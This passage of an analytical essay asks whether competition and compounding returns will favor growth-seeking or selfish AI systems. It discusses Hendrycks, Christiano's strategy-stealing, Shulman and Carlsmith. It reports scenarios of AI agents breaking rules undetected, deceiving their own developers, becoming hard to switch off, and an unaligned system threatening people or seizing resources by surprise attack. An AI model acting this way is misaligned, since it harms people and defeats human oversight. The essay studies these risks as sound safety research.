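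Such a tax may be harder to collect than to set. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within one year at a 100% return. The low-tax country might then grow so much larger than the others that they couldn't punish it. They conclude that capital taxes need international agreement. They hope AI systems might help by monitoring compliance and making threats of punishment credible, but they call this hope tenuous.

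They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, because around half of what people leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend, so the tax does less to discourage saving. An inheritance tax would do little about an AI owner's wealth, because the AI need never die.

Another option is to require large owners to spend. American foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, and Trammell and Patel think this minimum would be close to meaningless when returns are many times higher than 5%. That seems too pessimistic for a return of 30%, because an AI system that had to spend 5% of its wealth each year could save only 83% of its returns and would need about 460 years to reach half, instead of 102. But at a return of 100%, it could obey the rule and save 95%. It could also try to count research or other investments as spending.

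Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* considers a future in which human fortunes last forever, and says governments would quite likely tax them away. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism drives growth, and they may be less generous to immortal plutocrats who do no work. Voters would presumably be even less willing to let an AI system keep such a fortune.

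A government could also confiscate the money, and even a small annual risk of this adds up over a century. An AI owner facing a 1% chance of confiscation each year would have about a 36% chance of keeping its fortune for the 102 years it needs. If the annual risk were 4.5%, its chance of keeping the fortune that long would be about 1%.

All of these policies require a government that people still control. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without human labour, partly because ordinary people could still cause enough destruction to demand a say. In a comment on their essay, the researcher Jan Kulveit argued that threats such as engineered diseases endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. He expects people's control of the state to weaken at about the same time as their share of income falls. If he is right, taxes and confiscation are most likely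 to work early, while AI fortunes are small.

### Who holds the wealth and what it is for

Compounding can explain who ends up with the wealth, but very little about what they will do with it. Suppose three AI systems each own 1% of everything and save 95% of their returns. They will be equally rich in a hundred years, even if one plans to cure diseases, another wants to fill the galaxy with monuments to itself, and the third wants as much computing capacity as possible. Patel remarked that it doesn't matter what such an optimiser is greedy for, and gave the example of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that uses each solar system it reaches to build more probes. He is right about which owners come to dominate, but how those owners use their wealth matters enormously to anyone living in the world they dominate.

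How much a system saves depends partly on its final aims, however. A system that cares about people alive today would buy malaria nets this year, and money spent on nets doesn't compound. A system that cares equally about people in the distant future can invest its money and spend it later. Compounding therefore gives systems with patient aims a growing share of wealth relative to systems with urgent ones, even when the urgent aims are good. Developers could train a system to postpone its generosity, but people who need help now would then go without it.

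When AI systems only manage wealth, the owner's patience matters more than the system's. If the retired teacher withdraws her income every month, her obedient fund manager can't save it. In a world of intent-aligned managers, the most patient people would increase their share of wealth. Compounding strengthens the case for value alignment only where AI systems own wealth themselves or run firms that decide how much profit to keep.

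The June 2026 interview hardly touched on alignment. Patel said his argument didn't depend on AI systems being so misaligned that they kill everybody. Trammell said that having a few developers with enough of a lead to slow down might be better for safety, and that the public could still share the profits if those companies had many shareholders. Patel leaned towards having many competing developers, partly because a government can easily threaten a single dominant one. Neither discussed whether better training could change a rich AI system's goals.

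The effects of better training would have to last a long time to influence how the wealth is used. If there were a 1% chance each year that retraining or a successor model replaced an AI system's aims, the original aims would have about a 36% chance of lasting the 102 years. The wealth could still grow as projected but be used for a purpose the original system was never trained to have.

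## Testing whether competition selects values

The structural argument against value alignment starts from the fact that compounding rewards owners who reinvest, whatever their aims. On this view, if developers built a thousand generous AI systems and one that pursued only growth, that one would eventually own almost everything. Values that slow growth would then lose their influence on the economy, even if every developer but one had done a good job.

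### From firms to AI systems

This argument is older than AI. In the mid-twentieth century, critics objected to economists' assumption that firms maximise profit, because managers lacked the information and tools to work out how. Armen Alchian answered in 1950 that the managers' reasoning didn't matter, because only firms that made profits survived. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that a business whose decisions happen to maximise profit will gain resources and expand, while others tend to shrink. On this view, economists could predict what firms would do without knowing what anyone in them wanted.

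Alchian made a weaker claim about selection than Friedman did. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Alchian's comparison with a race, which the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". Selection only removes firms that do worse than their actual rivals. If every AI system in an industry gave a tenth of its profits to charity, none would fall behind for doing so until a newcomer that gave nothing entered the industry.

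*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) extends the argument from firms to everything people value. Someone discovers how to win by giving up a value, and rivals must give it up too or be replaced. Everyone ends up about where they started relative to one another, but the value is gone. *Notes From Moloch*, a page of extracts from the essay, includes arms races and political campaigning as examples. Alexander's remedy is a single powerful entity that holds human values and can stop the race. This version of the structural argument leads back to value alignment, because the outcome would depend on that entity's aims.

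Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied the argument to AI systems in detail. In his scenario, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first one has and a few more, so it tends to do better. Competitors copy it. Supervisors who find no errors for months stop checking, and companies give their agents vaguer goals and access to bank accounts. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, with little human influence over the result. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish. He thinks this could happen even if some developers build altruistic systems, because less altruistic systems from other developers would outcompete them.

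Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. The definition is so broad that an AI system can count as selfish for doing a job so well that a worker becomes unemployed. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. A system with excellent final aims could do either. Hendrycks's argument is therefore mainly about how successful systems will behave while gaining power, and is less informative about what they would do with their wealth afterwards.

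### What economists have proved

Economists who later tried to prove Alchian and Friedman's intuition for firms found exceptions. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that when profits fluctuate randomly, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail in the end. It pays out all its cash above a certain level, so a run of losses eventually exhausts its reserves. Firms that keep more money than their shareholders would like have some chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all those that survive for a long time will be firms that did not maximise profits for their owners. An AI-run firm that hoarded cash could also improve its chances of survival.

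In another model, Blume and Easley found that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. As firms grow, they change prices, and the new prices can change which firms are most profitable.

The results for investors are clearer. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. For example, a farmer could buy a contract that pays only if it rains on her field next Tuesday. Blume and Easley found that a trader's long-run survival in these economies depends entirely on patience and beliefs.

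Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a simple formula for cases where each period's outcome is independent of the last. Every trader has a survival index

s = log β − Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

where β is the weight the trader puts on enjoyment one period from now relative to enjoyment today. For each possible outcome, p is its true probability and q is the probability the trader believes. The sum, called relative entropy, measures how wrong the trader is, and it is zero for someone whose beliefs are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest one in the market eventually loses everything.

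### A wager between two traders

Suppose Ann and Ben start equally rich and bet every period on an event whose true chance is 0.6. Ann believes the chance is 0.6 and Ben believes it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of what they consume adds the same amount of satisfaction. They are equally patient, so they save the same fraction of their wealth.

Traders like these divide their savings between the two possible outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. Ann puts 60% on the event happening and 40% on it not happening, while Ben puts 50% on each. The price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. If the event happens, each dollar Ann saved becomes about $1.09 and each dollar Ben saved becomes about $0.91. If it doesn't, each of Ann's dollars becomes about $0.89 and each of Ben's becomes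 about $1.11.

Ben's wealth relative to Ann's therefore falls by a sixth when the event happens and rises by a quarter when it doesn't. The falls are smaller but more frequent. In ten typical periods, the event happens six times and Ben's relative wealth is multiplied by (5/6)⁶ × (5/4)⁴, or about 0.82. The average change in its logarithm per period is

0.6 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ −0.0201

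so it shrinks by about 2% a period and halves in about 34 periods.

Luck matters a lot at first. After 34 periods, Ben still has about a one in four chance of being richer than Ann. In a typical run, his share of their combined wealth takes about 228 periods to fall to 1%. That is less than a year if they settle a bet every trading day, but more than two centuries if they settle one a year. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, a 2008 paper, found that selection against investors with wrong beliefs about economic growth was "excessively slow" in its calibrations, even when everyone had the same preferences.

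A patient investor can also outgrow a more accurate one. If Ben saved 98% of his wealth each period and Ann saved 95%, his extra saving would raise his relative wealth by about 3% a period, more than his mistakes would reduce it. He would eventually own nearly everything without correcting his beliefs, and market prices would come to reflect his error.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what Ann and Ben spend their money on. Ann might pay for opera and Ben for cancer research, and the result would be the same if they swapped causes. Blume and Easley point out that wealth shares in this kind of market change exactly as a statistician's probabilities would under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. But the outcomes of the bets are evidence only about the event, not about whether opera is better than cancer research.

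This selection therefore acts directly on accuracy and saving, but it can also indirectly affect what wealth is finally spent on. For example, a system that wants to help people this year will save less than one that can wait, and a system trained to admire wind farms might overestimate their profits.

### Where the proofs stop

The results for investors require complete markets, and real markets don't offer a bet on everything. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money. One investor knows this, while the other wrongly believes it triples. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the accurate investor can't profit from the mistake because nobody sells a contract for betting against it. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate investor's share falls to about 2.5% in nine rounds. If the market offered such a bet, the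 optimist would lose everything.

Their results also assume that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In an economy that grows fast enough, a trader whose appetite for consumption fades slowly can win despite having less accurate beliefs. This resembles the earlier point that owners who never have enough tend to accumulate wealth, whether they want more hospitals or more monuments.

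The more serious limitation for judging Hendrycks's argument is that traders in these models differ in their beliefs and in how long they can wait, but none can steal, lie or refuse to pay. Hendrycks worries about an agent that gains by breaking the rules when nobody is looking. If cheating is profitable, scruples reduce growth, and selection can act on them directly.

Competition could therefore affect an AI system's final aims and its scruples very differently. Suppose one system wants to fund opera, another wants to cure cancer, and both refuse to deceive customers. If deception is profitable and hard to detect, competition could favour versions of both that deceive, without favouring either aim over the other. Competition on its own gives more reason to worry about how AI systems get rich than to assume they will all end up wanting the same things.

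### Whether AI systems meet the conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, and he is probably right about AI systems in general. But selection changes a particular trait only if the conditions hold for that trait and there is enough time.

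AI systems will vary widely in skills and instructions. Hendrycks expects armies, companies and individuals to adapt them to their own needs, and he notes that groups of different models make fewer errors than a single model. But an army's system and a florist's system could be copies of one model, with different skills and instructions but the same final aims. Selection is also slower when aims vary less. Suppose growth-seeking systems grow 1% a year faster than the rest. Their share of the population would rise by about 0.25 percentage points in the first year if they started at half, but by only about 0.001 points if they started at one in a thousand. If a few developers all trained similar aims, selection on those aims could be much slower, although a single exception would be enough to start it.

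Inheritance is more complicated, because developers can copy a model perfectly and also change it on purpose. Hendrycks argues that traits can pass on even when developers train a new model from scratch, because they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. That is enough to satisfy Lewontin's condition. But developers can at least try to train different traits into every new model, which a lioness can't do with her cubs' instincts.

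Suppose half the AI sales agents in a market are honest and half exaggerate. Over a year, the number of exaggerators grows by 20% and the number of honest agents by 10%, so the exaggerators' share rises from 50% to about 52.2%. If developers then retrain 5% of the exaggerators to be honest, the share falls to about 49.6%. The Price equation, which Hendrycks relies on to apply Darwin's ideas outside biology, adds the change that comes from some variants growing faster to the change that happens as traits pass from one version to the next. In this example, developers have to retrain only about 4.2% of the exaggerators a year to cancel the effect of selection.

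Developers may not want to retrain their agents to be honest. If exaggeration sells, they could just as easily retrain honest agents to exaggerate, and retraining would then push in the same direction as competition. Developers also can't correct behaviour they don't notice. Hendrycks points out that training rewards a system for statements its human judges believe, so a system that knows more than they do may get more reward by telling them what they expect to hear. This favours traits that look good to the people doing the selecting. Retraining is therefore a strong defence against visible dishonesty, but a much weaker one against a system that deceives its developers too.

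For the third condition, Hendrycks lists several traits that could help a system spread, including being useful, appearing useful and being hard to switch off. For example, a company can easily replace an AI system that only drafts its letters, but it will hesitate to replace one that also runs its payroll and warehouse. This seems plausible, and it doesn't require the system to want to survive.

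He argues from history that competition has already made AI systems less safe. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play better, but its choice of moves was much harder to understand. Large language models then acquired skills that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. These examples are good evidence that developers will accept less understanding in return for better performance. They are weak evidence about whether competition selects AI systems' aims, because AlphaZero's developers chose its aim, winning board games, as deliberately as IBM chose Deep Blue's.

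Making a new version of an AI system can take much less time than finding out whether it does better than the old one. So even if millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, as Hendrycks suggests, selection may not have enough time to work. Ben's error halved his relative wealth only after 34 settled bets, and making a million copies of himself in the meantime would not have settled them any sooner. An AI system that writes advertisements gets results within hours, while one that plans railways may wait decades. Selection could therefore act quickly on persuasive advertising and very slowly on a plan for spending a fortune a century from now, since the plan doesn't affect profits until the spending begins.

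People could also weaken selection deliberately. Hendrycks thinks economic and international coordination could do this in principle, though he says it would take an unprecedented amount. He also considers building systems with better motivations, constraining their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. The first two are forms of alignment work, so even he doesn't treat selection as a reason to give up on training values.

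### Whether competition can produce good values

Millidge credits competition with producing human kindness and explains other human drives the same way. Affection helps people find allies, anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then built more abstract ideas on these drives, such as duty and justice, which help strangers trade and live together. Millidge thinks AI systems could develop similar ideas for similar reasons, perhaps including a form of liberalism that lets systems with different aims cooperate.

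He also gives reasons to doubt that one type would take over. Energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, which encourages specialisation. Others also have a reason to become good at countering a successful type, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This preserves variety, but the surviving types needn't be good.

The argument about cooperation comes from the theory of repeated games. In an invented example, two AI trading firms each earn $3 million from an honest deal. A firm that cheats an honest partner makes $5 million once, but the partner never trusts it again, and each firm makes only $1 million from every later deal. If there is a 90% chance of another deal each time, a firm that stays honest earns an expected $30 million in total, and a firm that cheats earns $14 million. If the chance is only 20%, the honest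 firm earns $3.75 million and the cheating firm earns $5.25 million. With these payoffs, honesty is more profitable whenever the chance of another deal is above 50%.

One of Millidge's conditions is repeated dealings, which AI systems might meet better than people do because they can last longer and remember more. Reputation also matters, since a firm that cheats one partner may lose others who hear about it. Millidge expects AI systems to be good at tracking one another's behaviour, but a dishonest system might be able to escape its reputation by copying itself under a new name.

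Similar power is probably the hardest condition to meet. The cheated firm in the example can refuse further deals, but refusing does little good if the stronger firm can take what it wants. Millidge points out that a system stronger than any one rival may be weaker than all of them combined, so weaker systems could form a coalition. But he also describes two ways for one system to become much larger. An AI system could delegate to copies of itself, whereas ancient empires stopped growing partly because rulers had to rely on generals and officials who might betray them. AI systems could also merge instead of trading. Both make a single dominant system more likely.

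Even very cooperative AI systems might lack anything people would recognise as values. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. Millidge suggests that a system with enough computing power could work out each time whether cheating would benefit it, and cooperate only when it wouldn't. If AI systems could read one another's internal states, deception might disappear, and they would have little need to value honesty.

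One commenter on the talk objected that useful cooperation isn't real friendship, because someone who cooperates only for the benefits will betray an ally as soon as circumstances change. Another said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be a dead one. Someone also argued in the comments that no natural force, including competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, replying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans. A later commenter responded that the goodness had arisen among humans of similar power, and that people's treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

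Millidge's argument weakens the claim that competition inevitably leaves nothing of value, since human kindness is at least one counterexample. It gives much less reason to expect that people will benefit. Humans who can't offer powerful AI systems anything useful, and can't punish them for cheating, would be outside the conditions that made kindness advantageous. Millidge therefore advises aligning as many AI systems as possible, even if their values differ somewhat. If most systems cared about people, they would have good reason to join forces against one that didn't, so the ability to cooperate that competition gave them would benefit people. If few did, they could use that ability to divide the world's resources among themselves.

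## Testing whether well-aligned systems can compete and keep their values

The main reply to the selection argument relies on flexible influence. If a patient system competes exactly as its most ruthless rival does, and spends the influence it gains on its values only after the competition is over, selection won't favor the rival before then. But the patient system might be unable to do everything its rival does, or its values might change before it spends that influence.

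### Stealing a rival's strategy

Christiano (2019) made this reply explicit in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, an equally large group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win a two-player game in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, but they can't both win.

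Suppose people and the AI systems that serve them control 99% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI system controls the other 1%. Suppose also that the 99% is divided among 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned system. If that system has a good plan for gaining influence, each group has a plan about as good. Each of the 100 competitors can then expect about 1% of the influence in the long run, so the 99 groups together can expect about 99%. They might do even better by joining forces to shut the unaligned system down.

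Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* gives the argument from equal groups some mathematical support. It studies games in which every player picks an action and a rule divides one unit of resources among them, depending on their actions and on some fact about the world that may be unknown. The games are symmetric, so swapping two players' actions just swaps their shares. Taylor proved that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the resources, provided it knows how its opponents choose their actions.

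The proof splits the coalition into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposition, and has each group choose its actions the way the opposition does. By symmetry, all k groups expect equal shares, so the opposition can't expect more than 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives the 99% example.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one group as large as the opposing 40%, with 20% left over, so the theorem guarantees it only half of the resources. A commenter found that no better general guarantee is possible.

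The theorem gives a minority no useful guarantee. Suppose 100 firms each adopt one of a million technical standards, and the firms with the most popular standard split the whole market. If 60 firms secretly agree on a standard picked at random, the other 40 will almost certainly choose different ones and get nothing. So the theorem is reassuring only if most of the powerful AI systems start out well aligned.

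Taylor also points out that real strategies, unlike the game's actions, depend on circumstances. A group that owns wheat fields in Kansas can't simply copy a rival that mines lithium in Chile. It has to work out what the rival's approach would mean in Kansas, and Taylor leaves open how to do that in general.

### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He treats making it true as a research goal and doesn't claim that it is true.

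Alignment may put a system at a competitive disadvantage. If developers can make a system safe only by making it cautious or having it wait for human approval, a rival without those limits will act faster. If they can't align their most capable systems, an unaligned rival may also be better at predicting which resources will become valuable.

People also have bodies to protect and need food and breathable air, so an unaligned AI system could threaten them with a famine or pandemic that would do it little harm, and they couldn't make the same threat in return. They might not know they had an opponent if it had kept its existence secret. If it had a 50% chance of taking everything in a surprise attack, people's expected share would fall from 99% to about half before the economic competition started.

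An AI system can follow a single plan, whereas the owners of the 99% have different governments, laws and taboos, and many have no clear long-term goals. They might use up much of their advantage in quarrels with one another.

In the comments on his essay, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others may care little about the distant future and use up what they have. He suggests handling this by counting only the resources of those who do care. If people who plan for the long run hold a third of the 99%, they have 33% against the unaligned system's 1%, so they start with about 97% of the resources that matter for the distant future. Christiano thinks of this as a one-time loss that doesn't affect the rest of the argument. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, replied that a one-time loss could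 still be a large part of the universe's potential value.

One critic accepted the argument from equal groups but concluded from Christiano's list of ways the assumption fails that it is more or less totally false and not worth more thought. That seems too strong, because the failures vary widely in size. A slightly cautious system loses ground slowly and may have time to win before the loss matters, while a successful pandemic ends the contest at once.

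### Serving a user who makes mistakes

Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, which here means that they respect their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. Dai's main objection is that users make mistakes, and may reject a good strategy because it is too complicated for them to understand. Dai argued that an AI system that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that correctly understands the user's real goals and plans for them, especially if unaligned systems are ready to take advantage.

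Suppose the retired teacher's fund manager finds an excellent investment, but the teacher can't understand it and says no. An obedient manager drops it, so her fund grows more slowly than an AI-owned fund that buys it.

Christiano answered that he meant something more like wanting the AI system to make money and keep its user in control of it, not a preference as narrow as wanting to start a car company. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier essays gave much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano used the term narrowly when arguing that such systems were safe and broadly when arguing that they could compete.

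Christiano then explained that he meant what users would want on reflection, which can differ from what they say they want. Developers would train the deployed system to imitate an even smarter AI system, which would draw on everything the unaligned systems knew when judging which resources are useful. Another commenter listed six senses in which a preference could be short or long, and asked how Christiano could expect the actual user to be content. If reflection would change the teacher's mind, a plan that suits her after reflection may well upset her today.

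The clarified proposal could be competitive because it lets the manager pursue plans that the teacher doesn't understand. But she then has to trust the manager's prediction of what she would want after more thought, and she has little way to check it. Much of the appeal of an obedient manager was that she wouldn't need that kind of trust. Dai therefore seems right that the more a user insists on understanding each decision, the more growth she gives up when the best plans are complicated.

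### Shulman's race to the stars

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman described a contest in which good values would be almost no disadvantage. Two civilisations start settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people living rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land, build more probes and launch them at the next star or galaxy.

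Each probe needs an enormous store of information for navigation and manufacturing. Adding instructions to create good lives later might increase that store by one part in a billion. Since fuel, engines and machinery make up most of the probe, Shulman suggested that the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which would matter far less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

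The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to reach them. This limits how long the race can last, so the Locusts don't have time to turn such a small advantage into a large one. With unlimited space, even this handicap would eventually be decisive.

The Locusts would also waste a great deal, perhaps dismantling whole solar systems to make a few probes slightly faster. The Eudaimonians would do the same only while the extra speed gained them more galaxies than it used up. They would stop when little remained to gain, and would have no reason to dismantle the last places they reached.

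Robin Hanson, the economist whose work on "burning the cosmic commons" Shulman was answering, agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the initial frontier, but added that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter noted that the argument depends on settlers being able to defend what they reach, on their goals not mutating along the way, and on someone including the instructions.

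Shulman also answered the worry about mutation. Computers can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct errors, so accidental changes should be far rarer than in living things. He makes a convincing case that storing good values would put an AI system at little disadvantage. But his Eudaimonians don't act on those values until the race is over, so his case gives much less evidence about how acting on them earlier would affect a system's ability to compete.

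### The cost of spending early

Owners with urgent aims may not want to wait before spending on their values, and the compounding formula can be used to calculate how much this spending reduces their share of wealth. Suppose they hold 99% of all wealth, earn a return of 30% a year and spend 1% of that return on their values. Rivals hold the other 1%, earn the same return and spend none of it.

The owners' wealth grows by 29.7% a year and the rivals' by 30%, so the gap is 0.3% a year. The ratio of their fortunes starts at 99 to 1 and has to fall to 1 to 1. That takes ln(99) ÷ 0.003, or about 1,530 years. Spending more shortens the time in proportion:

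| Part of returns spent on values | Years until the share falls to half | Share after 30 years | Share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,530 | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| 10% | about 153 | 97.6% | 83% |
| 50% | about 31 | 52% | 0.003% |

The length of the race matters as much as the spending. Even owners who gave away a tenth of their returns would keep nearly all of their share if the race ended after 30 years, perhaps because owners had claimed every usable resource and could defend what they had, but they would lose most of it if the race lasted centuries.

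After 100 years, owners who spent 1% of their returns would be about 26% poorer than if they had reinvested everything, although their share would have fallen by only a third of a percentage point. In a race for a fixed supply of land or energy, their share is what matters. But if wealth could keep growing without limit, the 26% would be a real loss, and they would have to weigh it against the good their early spending did.

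The result also depends on the starting share. Owners who began with half of all wealth and spent 1% of their returns would have about 43% of it after 100 years.

Anything else that lowers the return has the same effect. If human checks on an aligned system reduced its return from 30% to 27%, it would fall behind as fast as if it gave away 10% of its returns. A company might be able to afford the checks or the giving, but not both.

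### Rivals that only want to grow

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete even if technical alignment puts AI systems at no disadvantage. He expects machines to eventually outcompete humans at almost all work, but human values could still direct that work, just as a teacher's values direct how an obedient manager invests her savings.

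Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition, including Alexander's essay on Moloch, too often confuse two problems. The first is a coordination problem, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and so would gain from a reliable agreement. Better technology might make such agreements easier. The second is a rival that wants the outcome everyone else is trying to avoid, and an agreement doesn't help there.

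His main example is a locust-like system, which values only growth and consuming resources. Suppose burning a galaxy would let a system reach the next one slightly faster. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would prefer not to burn it, because a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips, so it would welcome a truce. A locust-like system has no other use for the galaxy and would gain nothing from a truce. If burning galaxies wins the race, everyone else must burn them too or lose.

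Good values could disadvantage an AI system in ways besides making it reluctant to cheat and requiring it to protect fragile human bodies. The most effective strategy might require suffering or tyranny, which a good system would want to avoid because they are bad in themselves. Such a system may also stop to consider whether it is making a moral mistake while a less reflective rival carries on. Some bad values might also be easier to persuade others of.

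An audience member objected that many bad systems would have handicaps of their own. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was slightly unfair, since he could choose the most dangerous opponent from every possible set of values. A disadvantage against a hypothetical rival matters only if someone builds that rival or competition produces it. But Carlsmith thinks competition does push systems toward becoming such rivals, because a system that starts to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage.

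Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, because companies succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever has the money, and AI systems that wanted paperclips might have most of it.

The obvious remedy is to stop locust-like systems from existing or becoming powerful, which could mean banning their creation or limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. A central authority strong enough to enforce such rules could become totalitarian or stop people from learning and experimenting. People who support central control also tend to imagine the version they would prefer and end up with a worse one.

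He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. He is less sure how bad a world dominated by those values would be. Systems that build spaceships have to be intelligent, and consciousness might come with intelligence, so such a world might still contain some of what people value. But he thinks it could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to try it.

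In one published reply, a commenter estimated about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, in which case whoever reached a galaxy first could protect it with few resources. On that estimate, ignoring the locusts entirely would lose only about 20% of the expected value. The commenter still wanted serious precautions in case attack turned out to be easier.

Others questioned the 80%, and the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. The same commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a sufficiently advanced agent could cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything it reached. If so, one reckless system with few resources could ruin everyone's plans, however well they defended their own galaxies. So even if defence usually takes few resources, somebody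 may still need to police all of settled space, which raises Carlsmith's worry about central control again.

### Keeping the same values through the race

The patient strategy also assumes that the system that spends the money has the same values as the one that started saving it. One essay on whether values will ever become independent of competition argues that there is at least a 30% chance this assumption is false.

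An AI system whose goal is to spend its wealth on hospitals has to make sure that every improved version of itself keeps that goal. It may have to test each new design, delay an upgrade, or avoid sending copies of itself where it can't supervise them. A system that would accept any powerful successor, whatever its goals, can skip much of this. Waiting to fund hospitals until the competition is over doesn't remove the difference, because the first system has to do these checks while it is still competing.

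The cost could be much higher than that of a little generosity. Suppose each new generation of AI systems doubles its owner's wealth. Reckless owners release one every 12 months, and careful owners take 13 because they spend an extra month checking its values. After 13 years, the reckless owners have had 13 doublings and the careful ones 12, so the careful owners' relative wealth has halved. Starting with 99% of all wealth, they would fall to half in about 86 years, compared with 1,530 years for owners who spent 1% of their returns. (The numbers are invented, and a slower rate of improvement would make the delay less costly.)

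The error correction Shulman describes can ensure that a copy is identical to the original. But an improved successor differs by design, so its makers have to find out whether the differences affect its values. According to the essay, careful checking is likely to be a particular disadvantage when agents have access to new resources or new kinds of minds, because they have more to gain by moving quickly and less experience to rely on. In a settled world with no unclaimed resources, stable values might be an advantage.

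The essay notes that today's most powerful societies are not the ones that try hardest to stop their members' values from changing, which gives some support to the idea that preserving values is a competitive disadvantage. This is weak evidence about AI systems, because censorship also suppresses useful criticism, which testing an AI system's values need not do. A reliable test that required few resources would remove most of the disadvantage.

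If no such test exists, plans to build an AI system that competes fiercely for centuries and then returns to human values will probably fail. The essay estimates that a future run by something like an alien species would still be about 10% as good as one run by humans, and it argues that competition would also wear away fanatical aims such as making paperclips. Starting values could still have some influence, since several different ways of life might survive competition equally well. Similarly, people still have traits that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago.

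Values might not be safe after competition ends either. Millidge argues that agents free from competitive pressure tend to drift, and that most directions of drift lead to strange results nobody wanted. A system that had kept its aims through a century of fierce competition would still have to keep them afterward, when it used the wealth it had gained.

### A checklist for the cost of good values

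If the answers in the middle column are right, an AI system loses little by keeping good values. Slow losses from spending or checking become ruinous only if the competition lasts long enough, but a successful attack could be ruinous immediately.

| What to find out | Good values are cheap if | Good values may be ruinous if |
|---|---|---|
| How much do well-aligned systems control at the start? | They hold a large majority | They are a minority |
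| When do they spend on their values? | They wait, or spend a small part of their returns | They spend a large part throughout the race |
| How long does the race last? | Resources run out or ownership settles within decades | It continues for centuries |
| Can a small rival seize or destroy what others hold? | Defence is cheap and attacks are easy to see coming | A surprise attack can succeed |
| Does honesty reduce profits? | Others notice cheating and punish it | Cheating pays and stays hidden |
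| Do users have to understand each plan? | Simple plans do almost as well as complicated ones | The winning plans are too complicated to explain |
| How hard is it to check a successor's values? | Exact copies are good enough, or tests are quick | Every improved version needs slow checks |
| Will rivals make agreements? | They want something that waste would destroy | They want only growth |

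## Deciding how far law and institutions can do the work of values

If good values are hard to train into AI systems or costly to keep, people will need protection that doesn't depend on the systems' values. Law already protects people from one another this way. A baker can rent a shop from a landlord whose politics she detests, because the lease sets out what each owes the other and a court will enforce it.

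### Trading with strangers under shared law

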